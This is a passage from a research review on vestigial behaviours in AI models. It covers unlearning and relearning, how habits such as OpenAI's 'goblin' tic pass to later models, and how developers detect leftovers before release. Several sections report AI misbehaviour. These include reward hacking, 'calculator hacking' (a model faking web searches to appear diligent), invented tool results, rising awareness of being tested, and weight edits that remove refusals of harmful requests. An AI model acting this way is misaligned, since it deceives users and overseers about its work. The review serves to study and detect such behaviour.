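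Lee and colleagues tested whether a model's weights can retain a skill that its outputs no longer show. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two almost matched. When both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

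In the coding study, hacking might have returned quickly because the corrected model still hacked 3% of the time. In the Korean experiment, the outputs matched almost exactly before relearning began, so a difference in outputs is unlikely to explain how fast relearning was. The old weights evidently held something useful for Korean that did not show in the outputs.

### Distilling into a fresh network

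If the trace is in the old weights, one remedy is distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the old model's outputs. Lee and colleagues used standard methods to suppress models' ability in either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same design. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

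The quality of the suppression also mattered. On arithmetic, one method trained the model to spread its probability evenly over possible outputs when given problems it was meant to forget. The model then had 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to forget. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and the student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that only partly erases the suppressed weights before distillation:

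θ(new) = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old network to discard. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more distillation to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

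The evidence is weaker for a model that others pre-trained. With α at 0.25, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore in Gemma 2 2B, but scores on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. Unlearning beforehand adds little to the cost for a developer who already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run.

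### A behaviour that returned around an intact edit

A developer can also suppress a behaviour by editing the weights directly. Researchers first find a direction d in the network's internal activity that goes with the behaviour, then change each matrix W that writes to that activity:

W′ = W − d dᵀW

The edited matrices can no longer produce any output along d. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, August 2026) used full or partial versions of this edit to suppress refusals in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

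They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, about 0.1% of which were paired with refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. But fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit itself in any run. It changed the weights along d more than along random directions, but rarely in a way that would undo the edit. The models must therefore have recovered the behaviour by another route, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. A developer who checked only the weights would have found the edit intact and might have assumed that the models still complied with harmful requests.

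How much of the original behaviour returned depended on the training. Reinforcement learning on human preferences, which used different data, removed only 2% of the edit's effect on refusals. A second edit, which strengthened a direction associated with brevity, shortened answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average. After fine-tuning on data that contained little to oppose short answers, the average rose to 68.6 tokens, although the effect disappeared completely in one of the five models.

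Glass and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned to refuse, so we cannot tell whether the fine-tuned models reused an old ability or relearned refusal from the few examples they received. The experiment does show that suppression can fail during routine training not intended to reverse it.

### Unlearning for agents

Unlearning in reinforcement learning agents has usually targeted an environment or a set of trajectories (records of the situations, actions and rewards in past attempts). In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it. One of their methods minimises the estimated value of the agent's actions in that environment while holding the values elsewhere constant. In a grid world, the number of steps the agent needed to reach its goal rose from 19.34 to 55.8, with little change in most other environments.

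An agent retrained without the environment to be forgotten performed about as well there as the original, because it had learned general skills from the other environments. Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining does not meet their objective. However, unlearning usually aims to match an agent that has never seen the environment, and by that standard their method goes too far, because it makes the agent perform worse there.

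*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove the influence of targeted trajectories from agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded ones. The method first lowers the agent's estimated value of actions in the targeted trajectories while raising it in the rest, then brings its values on the remaining trajectories back towards the original agent's. This took about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining, and the final agents' returns were within about 2% of a retrained agent's. The method removed between 90.5% and 99.5% of the targeted trajectories, depending on the task, as measured by a tool that checks whether the agent still resembles copies trained with them. An agent could pass that check and still differ from one trained without the targeted trajectories.

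Neither kind of target fits a vestigial behaviour well, because an agent may carry the behaviour into new situations. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents whose conventions had become obsolete. In one task, the convention was for one simulated robot to hold back at a narrow passage while another went through. They defined each convention as a pattern that any members of the team could perform. When they applied trajectory deletion, the convention survived in all five benchmarks, and in two they could elicit it exactly as often as before.

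Blocking the convention while the agents ran lowered the highest rate at which testers could elicit it in the passage task from 75.5% to 34.1%, but the team's return fell from 47.5 to 29.6 because the agents kept attempting the old manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues' method, CARVE, finds the decisions that make the convention more likely, changes only weights that matter less for other behaviour, and teaches the team an alternative. It lowered the rate to 34.0% and raised the return to 158.2.

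Teaching an alternative seems important. In three of the benchmarks, four other training methods eliminated the convention but left the team with a return of zero. CARVE also eliminated it in those three, though in a cooking game the return still fell from 216 to 109. Wu and colleagues tested the edited teams with swapped roles and unfamiliar starting positions but not with further training, so it is unclear whether CARVE erases a convention or suppresses it.

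In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour and memory separately. They trained a robot arm on 130 human demonstrations of placing a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. The detection score in the table is the probability that a test ranks one of those 30 demonstrations as more familiar to the policy than a comparable one that was not in its training data.

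| Policy | Successful placements out of 20 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1.000 |
| Trained further on the good demonstrations | 9 | 1.000 |
| Edited towards the correct actions | 18 | 1.000 |
| Retrained without the 30 | 20 | 0.639 |

The edit almost completely repaired the robot's behaviour but left the evidence of the bad demonstrations intact. It corrected the robot's actions around the point where the bad demonstrations diverged from the good ones, which is only 8.6% of the bad demonstrations' frames. The policy still fitted the endings of those demonstrations unusually closely. Gradient ascent could lower the detection score to the level of a retrained policy, but in that run it moved the robot's actions further from those of a retrained policy. By combining both measures, Li and colleagues could distinguish every edited policy from 19 retrained ones.

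*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures whether a language-model agent still completes its tasks and whether it repeats the exact sequence of actions it should forget. An agent could pass the second test by changing a single step, so another language model also judges how similar the new sequence is to the original.

### From facts to habits and goals

Facts are convenient for these tests because nobody can guess an invented birthday. Habits are less convenient, because the shop's agent might start offering discount codes after a little training even if it had never done so before. The return of a habit is therefore evidence of a retained trace only if it happens faster than in a control agent that never had the habit. For a related reason, Deeb and Roger's method does not extend to abilities, which are difficult to divide into parts that don't help to teach one another.

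Habits that come from reward or fine-tuning may resemble the invented birthdays more than they resemble facts from pre-training, which is mildly encouraging. But the model also learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and their names returned. The two experiments differed in several ways. For example, Deeb and Roger unlearned plain statements and retrained on multiple-choice questions, whereas Yoon and colleagues used the same question format throughout. If form matters as much as the second experiment suggests, the shop could revive the discount habit by fine-tuning on new conversations that follow the old promotional script, even if none contains a code.

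How thoroughly a developer needs to remove something also depends on what it is. Someone may deliberately retrain a model to recover dangerous knowledge, but probably nobody would do that for an expired discount code. Suppressing the code may therefore be enough for the shop, provided the suppression survives the shop's own later training. Relearning speed matters more with reward hacking, because a future fault in the scoring could start rewarding the old behaviour again.

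Goals are probably harder to remove than fixed responses. Brown and Young's maze agents pursued features of their first goal by routes they had never taken, so deleting the recorded routes might well leave their preference for those features in place. Deleting trajectories similarly left the team conventions in place. Making an agent perform worse in one maze would also not address a preference it shows in all of them.

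Those maze agents could be used to test this directly. An experimenter could take agents trained first on a blue object and then on a red one, use an unlearning method to lower the value they place on blue, and check whether they now choose between objects as control agents never trained on blue do. The experimenter would then reward both groups for reaching blue objects. If the unlearned agents learned to prefer blue faster than the controls, the method would only have suppressed the old goal.

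## How old behaviours pass to new models

Developers replace their models every few months, but a behaviour can outlast the model that first learned it because new models are rarely built from nothing. A new model may inherit the behaviour by starting from an older model's weights, or by training on an older model's answers or on web text about older models.

### The goblin case

The best-documented example is the goblin habit in OpenAI's chatbot models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

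The use of creature words increased more with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation followed. These words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. The prompt alone could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful images.

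OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to check whether training had contributed. Codex compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half the datasets. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference could have mattered, because small advantages add up over many updates.

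The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. This suggests that the reward mostly strengthened something that both kinds of answer share, as the earlier two-context model illustrates. Suppose a model uses creature words with probability σ(a) in ordinary answers and σ(a + b) in Nerdy ones, and that these rates start at 0.1% and 7%. If training raises a by 1, they become about 0.27% and 17%, which is 2.7 and 2.4 times as high. If training raises only b, the ordinary rate does not change.

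Training on the models' own outputs may then have spread the habit further. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as examples in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

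The company retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, the company told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction in full.

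There is also some evidence from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site that compares models, as saying it saw the habit in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed it. The post also describes tests in which GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The model was asked ten times each for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word beginning with G and ending in N, and topics for a conversation about fantasy. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a rate of up to about 26% for that prompt, and none of the prompts called for a metaphor. One commenter who had asked the model for a wry sense of humour reported goblins every other turn.

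### How far the case fits the definition

Training certainly rewarded the behaviour, though by accident. The reward existed because of the Nerdy personality, and that reason lapsed when the company retired the personality. GPT-5.4's remaining references to goblins are therefore good candidates for a vestigial behaviour, but not very informative ones, because the model's weights were already frozen by then.

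GPT-5.5 would be a more informative case if its training had continued for some time without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the reward was active during that training. If it was, GPT-5.5 learned or strengthened the habit while training still rewarded it, and only the feature that justified the reward had gone. A developer would then have to change the reward to remove the habit. If the reward was not active, the habit must have come from GPT-5.5's starting weights, the reused answers or both, and a developer would have to change the data or the starting model.

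There is also no control model. Earlier models are an imperfect substitute because they differ from GPT-5.5 in much more than the Nerdy reward. Programmers wrote about gremlins and gnomes long before chatbots existed, so some creature metaphors would probably appear without any reward. A proper control would share GPT-5.5's pre-training and later training stages, but its Nerdy reward would be unaffected by creature words and its training data would contain none of the older models' goblin answers.

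A model trained entirely after the repair would provide another test. If it still mentioned goblins more than a control did, the habit would have outlasted both the feature and the reward. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026 and reports few comparable measurements for the newest models. Its discussion of GPT-6 covers dense wording and repeated explanations but gives no figures for goblins, so it does not show that the habit has gone.

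### From one prompt to all prompts

A habit confined to a retired personality does little harm, because nobody will use its system prompt again, but it matters more if the habit has spread to ordinary answers. To study how such habits spread, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing the word "goblin" under a different system prompt, then tested it under the other prompts.

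How widely a habit spread depended heavily on the system prompt used in training. When Qwen3-4B learned under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When a model learned under a "playful mentor" prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal activity close to the model's activity with no system prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between distance from this no-prompt activity and confinement of the habit to the training prompt was 0.72.

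This result fits poorly with the simplest account of the OpenAI case, in which behaviour rewarded under a playful prompt spreads directly to everything else. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit by example, while OpenAI used reward. Earlier training can also matter. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt. When it then learned a reward-hacking habit under the playful prompt, the habit spread everywhere, and the gap between its rate under that prompt and its rate elsewhere fell from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

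Reused answers can pass on a habit more directly. If a developer collects answers written under the Nerdy prompt and uses them as training examples under a generic prompt, the new model learns the habit in the context from which habits spread most easily. This is a hypothesis, because OpenAI has not said which prompts accompanied the reused answers. A simple precaution would be to keep the original prompt with any answer a developer reuses.

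A penalty can also limit how far a behaviour spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, while penalising it for changing how it behaved with no system prompt. The average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. Unlike an ordinary penalty for departing from a reference model, this one left the model free to change under the training prompt.

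### Reusing an older model's answers

A simple calculation shows when reused answers keep a rare habit going. Let p be the share of the old model's answers that contain the habit, and let m be the share of the new model's examples that the old model wrote. The developer keeps only some of the old answers, and those with the habit are s times as likely to survive the selection. If the other examples never contain the habit, and the new model reproduces the frequencies in its data, its rate is about

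m × s × p

The habit grows from one model to the next if m × s is greater than 1. If half the examples come from the old model (m = 0.5) and the selection favours goblins threefold (s = 3), the rate is multiplied by 1.5 each generation, rising from 0.1% to 0.34% after three generations. If the developer then corrects the selection, s falls to 1 and the rate halves each generation, reaching 0.04% after three more. If 90% of the examples came from the old model instead, about a third of the habit would remain ten generations after the correction.

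By this calculation, a habit passed on only through reused answers usually fades, though this may take several models. It grows only if something still favours it, such as the faulty Nerdy reward. The calculation leaves out later reinforcement learning, which could raise or lower the rate.

Filtering the data lowers p directly if the developer knows what to look for. Mentions of goblins are easy to find with a word search. Mentions of pigeons are harder to find because nobody would think to search for them without an investigation. Filtering out every answer that mentions frogs would have removed mostly legitimate answers. Tendencies with no characteristic vocabulary are even harder to filter.

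*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated. They trained another model on the reasoning from those attempts, leaving out the request to cheat. The second model still became more inclined to cheat, probably because the reasoning still included thoughts about cheating. A developer who keeps only correct solutions from an older model could likewise pass on that model's way of thinking about the grader.

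### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation passes on habits more completely than training on selected answers does. The student model may learn to match the older model's probability for every possible next word, including words the older model seldom chooses. If the older model gives "goblin" a probability of 1% where a control model would give it 0.01%, the student can learn this difference even from a passage that doesn't contain the word.

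A student can even acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were numbers in a fixed format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

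The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, its weights move in the direction

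JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So whatever the data are about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it.

Suppose the shop's agent has two weights, a and b. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its tendency to offer discount codes depends on a alone. The promotion raised a from 0 to 1 and left b at 0. A new agent starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match the old agent's numbers. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, and the new agent acquires half of the discount tendency from numbers alone. An agent with different starting weights might use different connections for numbers and for discounts, in which case matching the numbers would not strengthen the discount habit.

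Subliminal learning also fits with the earlier distillation results of Lee and colleagues, whose randomly initialised students did not acquire much of the suppressed ability. Random initialisation seems to protect a student only from traits that do not show in the teacher's outputs. When a developer builds each new model by training the last one further, however, teacher and student have similar weights, and filtering out every creature word may not be enough to stop the habit passing on. Cloud and colleagues studied strong, current preferences in the teacher, so it is uncertain how well a weak vestigial behaviour would pass on in this way.

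### The optimiser's stored state

The trace of discarded data that Xu found in the optimiser's momentum came from a hidden trait of this kind. Xu trained small models on number sequences from either a teacher model biased towards owls or a neutral one, then removed both sources and continued training on other data.

To find where the trace was, Xu copied parts of the training state from an owl run into a matching neutral run. Copying only the momentum did not immediately change the model's weights, internal activity or outputs, but as training continued, the weights and internal activity moved further and further from those of the untouched neutral run. Copying both the weights and the momentum reproduced nearly all of the final difference in behaviour.

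Depending on the later training, the same trace could weaken the trait, strengthen it or have almost no detectable effect. Xu designed three continuations of the training, which changed the log-likelihood of owl answers relative to a reference answer by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on average. In 42 ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. A developer cannot assume that a remaining trace will show up as the original behaviour, or that a test soon after removing the data will reveal it.

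This route is much more limited than the others. At the usual setting, the optimiser keeps 90% of its momentum at each update, so less than 0.01% of the original trace remains in the momentum after 100 updates, though its effects on the weights can last longer. Xu's models had between 135 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and most of the continuations lasted only 8 to 16 updates within a single run. A new model with a new optimiser inherits no momentum, so this mechanism mainly links successive stages of one run. A developer can rule it out by resetting the optimiser between stages, but that doesn't remove a trace already in the weights.

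### Text about earlier models

A new model can also learn about its predecessors from the web. Forethought points to experiments in which models trained on text about misbehaving AI systems behaved worse themselves. Later training removed most, but not all, of this effect. Forethought reasons that text about a particular product, such as ChatGPT, could affect that product's next model more than text about AI in general, although later training might again weaken the effect.

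ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins would be a good test case, because the web has contained many accounts of it since April 2026, often with sample answers. A later model trained on these accounts might mention goblins because it has learned both that it is ChatGPT and that ChatGPT mentions them. The original reward would then be an indirect cause, even though no weights or company data had passed between the models. To separate this route from the others, a developer could count creature metaphors throughout pre-training, as Kou and colleagues did with the word "wait", and compare models trained with and without the goblin articles.

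### How sticky behaviour is

Forethought's main concern is that standards of behaviour written for today's models will govern much more capable ones later, even though companies present those standards as provisional. OpenAI, for instance, writes its behavioural guidelines for models no more than three months ahead. Forethought calls inheritance through training data "direct inertia" and describes three other kinds of inertia that depend on people.

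Companies may keep a standard because changing it would mean consulting many departments again, rebuilding training methods and giving up behaviour tested in billions of conversations. Users may object to a change, as they did when OpenAI tried to drop GPT-4o. Other companies' software may also rely on the current behaviour. For example, a firm that expects a model to refuse harmful requests may have no filter of its own. Once the public expects a behaviour such as political impartiality, departures from it are easy to notice.

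Behaviour that survives for these reasons is often not vestigial. If outside software depends on a refusal, the refusal has a current purpose, even if not the original one. The clearest example of a vestigial behaviour would be following a rule that a company keeps rewarding only because nobody has reconsidered it. Forethought thinks this is especially likely if AI systems begin to improve one another very quickly, because people under pressure would tend to carry the last model's rules over to the next.

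Forethought expects direct inertia to be weak for narrow behaviours that people notice easily, because a developer can write training examples that contradict them. It expects broad attitudes and goals to be harder to change, because they affect many kinds of answer and no small set of examples covers them all. The essay gives no measurements for this judgement, but the judgement agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can remove a specific habit within a few updates.

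The goblin habit was about as narrow and visible as a behaviour can be, and it still reached another model. This does not contradict Forethought's view, because the difficulty was timing. The company first measured the habit in November but found its cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. When a new model begins training before developers understand the last one's problems, even an easily corrected habit can survive for a generation.

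Forethought recommends building the training data, tests and trial models for an alternative behaviour before anyone needs them. It also advises particular care when models gain a new ability, such as negotiating with strangers on a user's behalf, because later models may copy the first established behaviour for a long time. Similarly, developers could record which training data and later models have been influenced by a reward tied to an optional feature, so that when they retire the feature, they also search for whatever the reward left behind.

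## How to detect an obsolete behaviour before release

A developer who knows which rewards no longer apply can test for the behaviours those rewards produced. But some obsolete behaviours come from rewards that favoured something nobody noticed at the time, as with the goblins. To find those, the developer has to search the model's output without knowing what to look for.

### Testing for a suspected leftover

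The developer first needs a record of when each withdrawn reward, fixed bug and retired feature was active, which prompts it applied to, and which models and datasets it influenced. The developer then works out what each reward favoured, including anything unintended. OpenAI did this for the Nerdy reward by comparing the scores of answers with and without creature words. This check requires the old scoring code, which is therefore worth keeping after the reward is withdrawn. The shop would predict too many codes from its discount reward, and perhaps also pointless visits to the offers page.

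The developer then puts the agent in situations where the behaviour achieves nothing. The change has to appear in the prompt or the tool outputs, because switching off the reward doesn't affect a model whose weights are frozen for the test. The shop could tell its agent that the promotion has ended and the offers page is empty, ask a separate copy whether the promotion is still running, and count how often the agent opens the page anyway. The control agent gets the same conversations, since it may sometimes open the page for other reasons. If the suspected leftover is reasoning text, forced answers can help in a similar way.

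*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a test for reward hacking. The researchers trained some models on tasks with a loophole and others on the same tasks without one. In one maths version, the loophole was a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer. To check whether a response depended on the hint, they replaced it with a wrong one. A model that solves the problem itself should still be right, while a model that copies the hint will fail.

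Giving a model a wrong hint is a stricter test than removing the hint. It is also better for finding vestigial behaviours, because a model can't show a copying habit when it has no hint to copy. The models in this study had trained with the loophole open, so their copying was not vestigial.

Developers can find out when a behaviour arose by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares an early and a late checkpoint from one long run of reinforcement learning. Signs that the model was aware of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Something in that run evidently encouraged them, but two checkpoints cannot show which reward was responsible. To test a suspected reward, the developer has to return to the last checkpoint before it was introduced and repeat the later training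 without it. The resulting model serves as the control, and producing it takes less compute than training again from the beginning.

If the behaviour was already common before the reward began, most of it was inherited. If it rose under the reward, then levelled off or declined after the reward ended but stayed above the control, it is probably a leftover. If it kept rising after the reward ended, it probably has some current incentive, which the developer should look for first.

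### Simulating a release

For leftovers that nobody suspects, the developer needs a wide range of realistic prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduces a method that takes them from real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message.
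2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to count each kind, and take the rates in the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

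Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content, such as graphic violence, and others involving deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. These tests cover only forbidden content, so the comparison with the simulation is limited to that. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16. The median error in the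 simulation's forecasts of these rates was a factor of 1.5.

Assuming that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimate was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation did well mainly where the rate changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of 11 such categories. The previous model's rate already predicts an old habit that persists at a steady rate, so the simulation adds most when a habit grows, fades or appears for the first time.

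The model also rarely identifies the simulated conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in every group of conventional tests. This helps in a search for obsolete behaviours, because a habit learned on graded tasks may be more or less common when the prompt resembles a test.

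The method can only find behaviours that the sampled conversations trigger. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. Recent conversations also seldom contain the prompts that went with retired features, so a habit tied to such a prompt may not appear. A developer could add those prompts to the sample by hand.

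Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### The calculator-hacking case

The study's one new kind of misalignment, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, appeared in GPT-5.1. A training bug had rewarded superficial web use, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

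A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What is oai-calculator and why is GPT calling it often?*, may show what an obsolete behaviour looks like from outside. Developers found that some web searches began with the query "calculator: 1+1", even when no calculation was needed. One wondered whether the model was checking its connection. The thread doesn't identify the model, so these searches could have another cause.

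According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. It must therefore have occurred in more than 322 of every 100,000 replies, which was the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and found that their automated search would have caught the behaviour beforehand. This is encouraging, but a behaviour that common is easier to find than a rarer one.

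OpenAI knew what to look for by the time of GPT-5.4, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a check for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". It concludes from the simulated rates for all the behaviours checked that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely.

The measured rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2. The forecast comes from a version of their method that they improved after the release but finalized before looking at the outcomes.

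To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. This one did not do so for the behaviours with the worst forecasts, so the mixture of conversations was not the main problem. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replies came through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this. Such differences probably have an especially strong effect on a habit of misusing a tool.

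Tools are difficult to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as websites and files. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate coding agents' tools. They gave it the original tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was then shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

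OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a more careful forecasting method. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. When GPT-5.5 answered its own past conversations again, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. That figure covers only forbidden content, so it does not show that the method would now predict calculator hacking correctly.

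### Were the later cases vestigial?

The answer depends on whether OpenAI had fixed the bug before it trained GPT-5.4, and neither Williams and colleagues nor OpenAI's shorter account of their work gives a date for a fix.

Calculator hacking fell at least 29-fold between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as we would expect if OpenAI had fixed the bug or trained against the behaviour in between. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1, though this figure combines many kinds of deception.

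The later rise from 11.0 to 35.2 is harder to explain as a simple leftover, because a behaviour that is no longer rewarded would normally hold steady or fade. A new incentive may have favoured the behaviour, GPT-5.4 may have learned it from reused answers, or the model may just have used the browser more. Changes in users' requests could also matter, since Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models.

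OpenAI could narrow this down by giving both models the same messages and the same working browser, which would remove differences in what users asked. It could then use the rewards that trained GPT-5.4 to score that model's replies with and without the pointless calculation. If the calculation raised the score, training was still encouraging it. If not, OpenAI could compare GPT-5.4 with a control model trained without the original bug to measure how much of the behaviour was left over from that bug.

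### How many replies a search needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of at least one case in n random replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the sample size n must be about 3/p, where p is the fraction of replies that show the behaviour, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A behaviour that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies therefore needs a sample of about 100,000. A single case is easy to dismiss as a grading error, so the table also gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten.

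| Cases per 100,000 replies | Sample for one case | Sample for ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.4) | 8,500 | 45,000 |
| 11.0 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.2) | 27,000 | 143,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 524,000 |
| 0.5 | 600,000 | 3.1 million |
| 0.01 | 30 million | 157 million |

Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample held at least ten cases of it. They also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000. This rate is nearly the same as in the first example, but ruling it out took seven times as much data.

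Comparing a rare behaviour with a control takes even more data. Suppose the agent shows the behaviour 3 times in 100,000 replies and the control shows it once. The developer needs about 780,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

False alarms can also outnumber the real cases. If a grading model wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a sample of 100,000 will produce about 100 false alarms alongside three real cases. Grading the old and new models in the same way helps if false alarms are equally common in both, but they may not be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but suggests that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms and affected the two models differently.

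### Making rare behaviour easier to see

A developer can reduce the number of samples by exaggerating what training changed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes a method called model diff amplification. At each token, it takes the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) from before and after a stage of training and computes

amplified = after + α(after − before)

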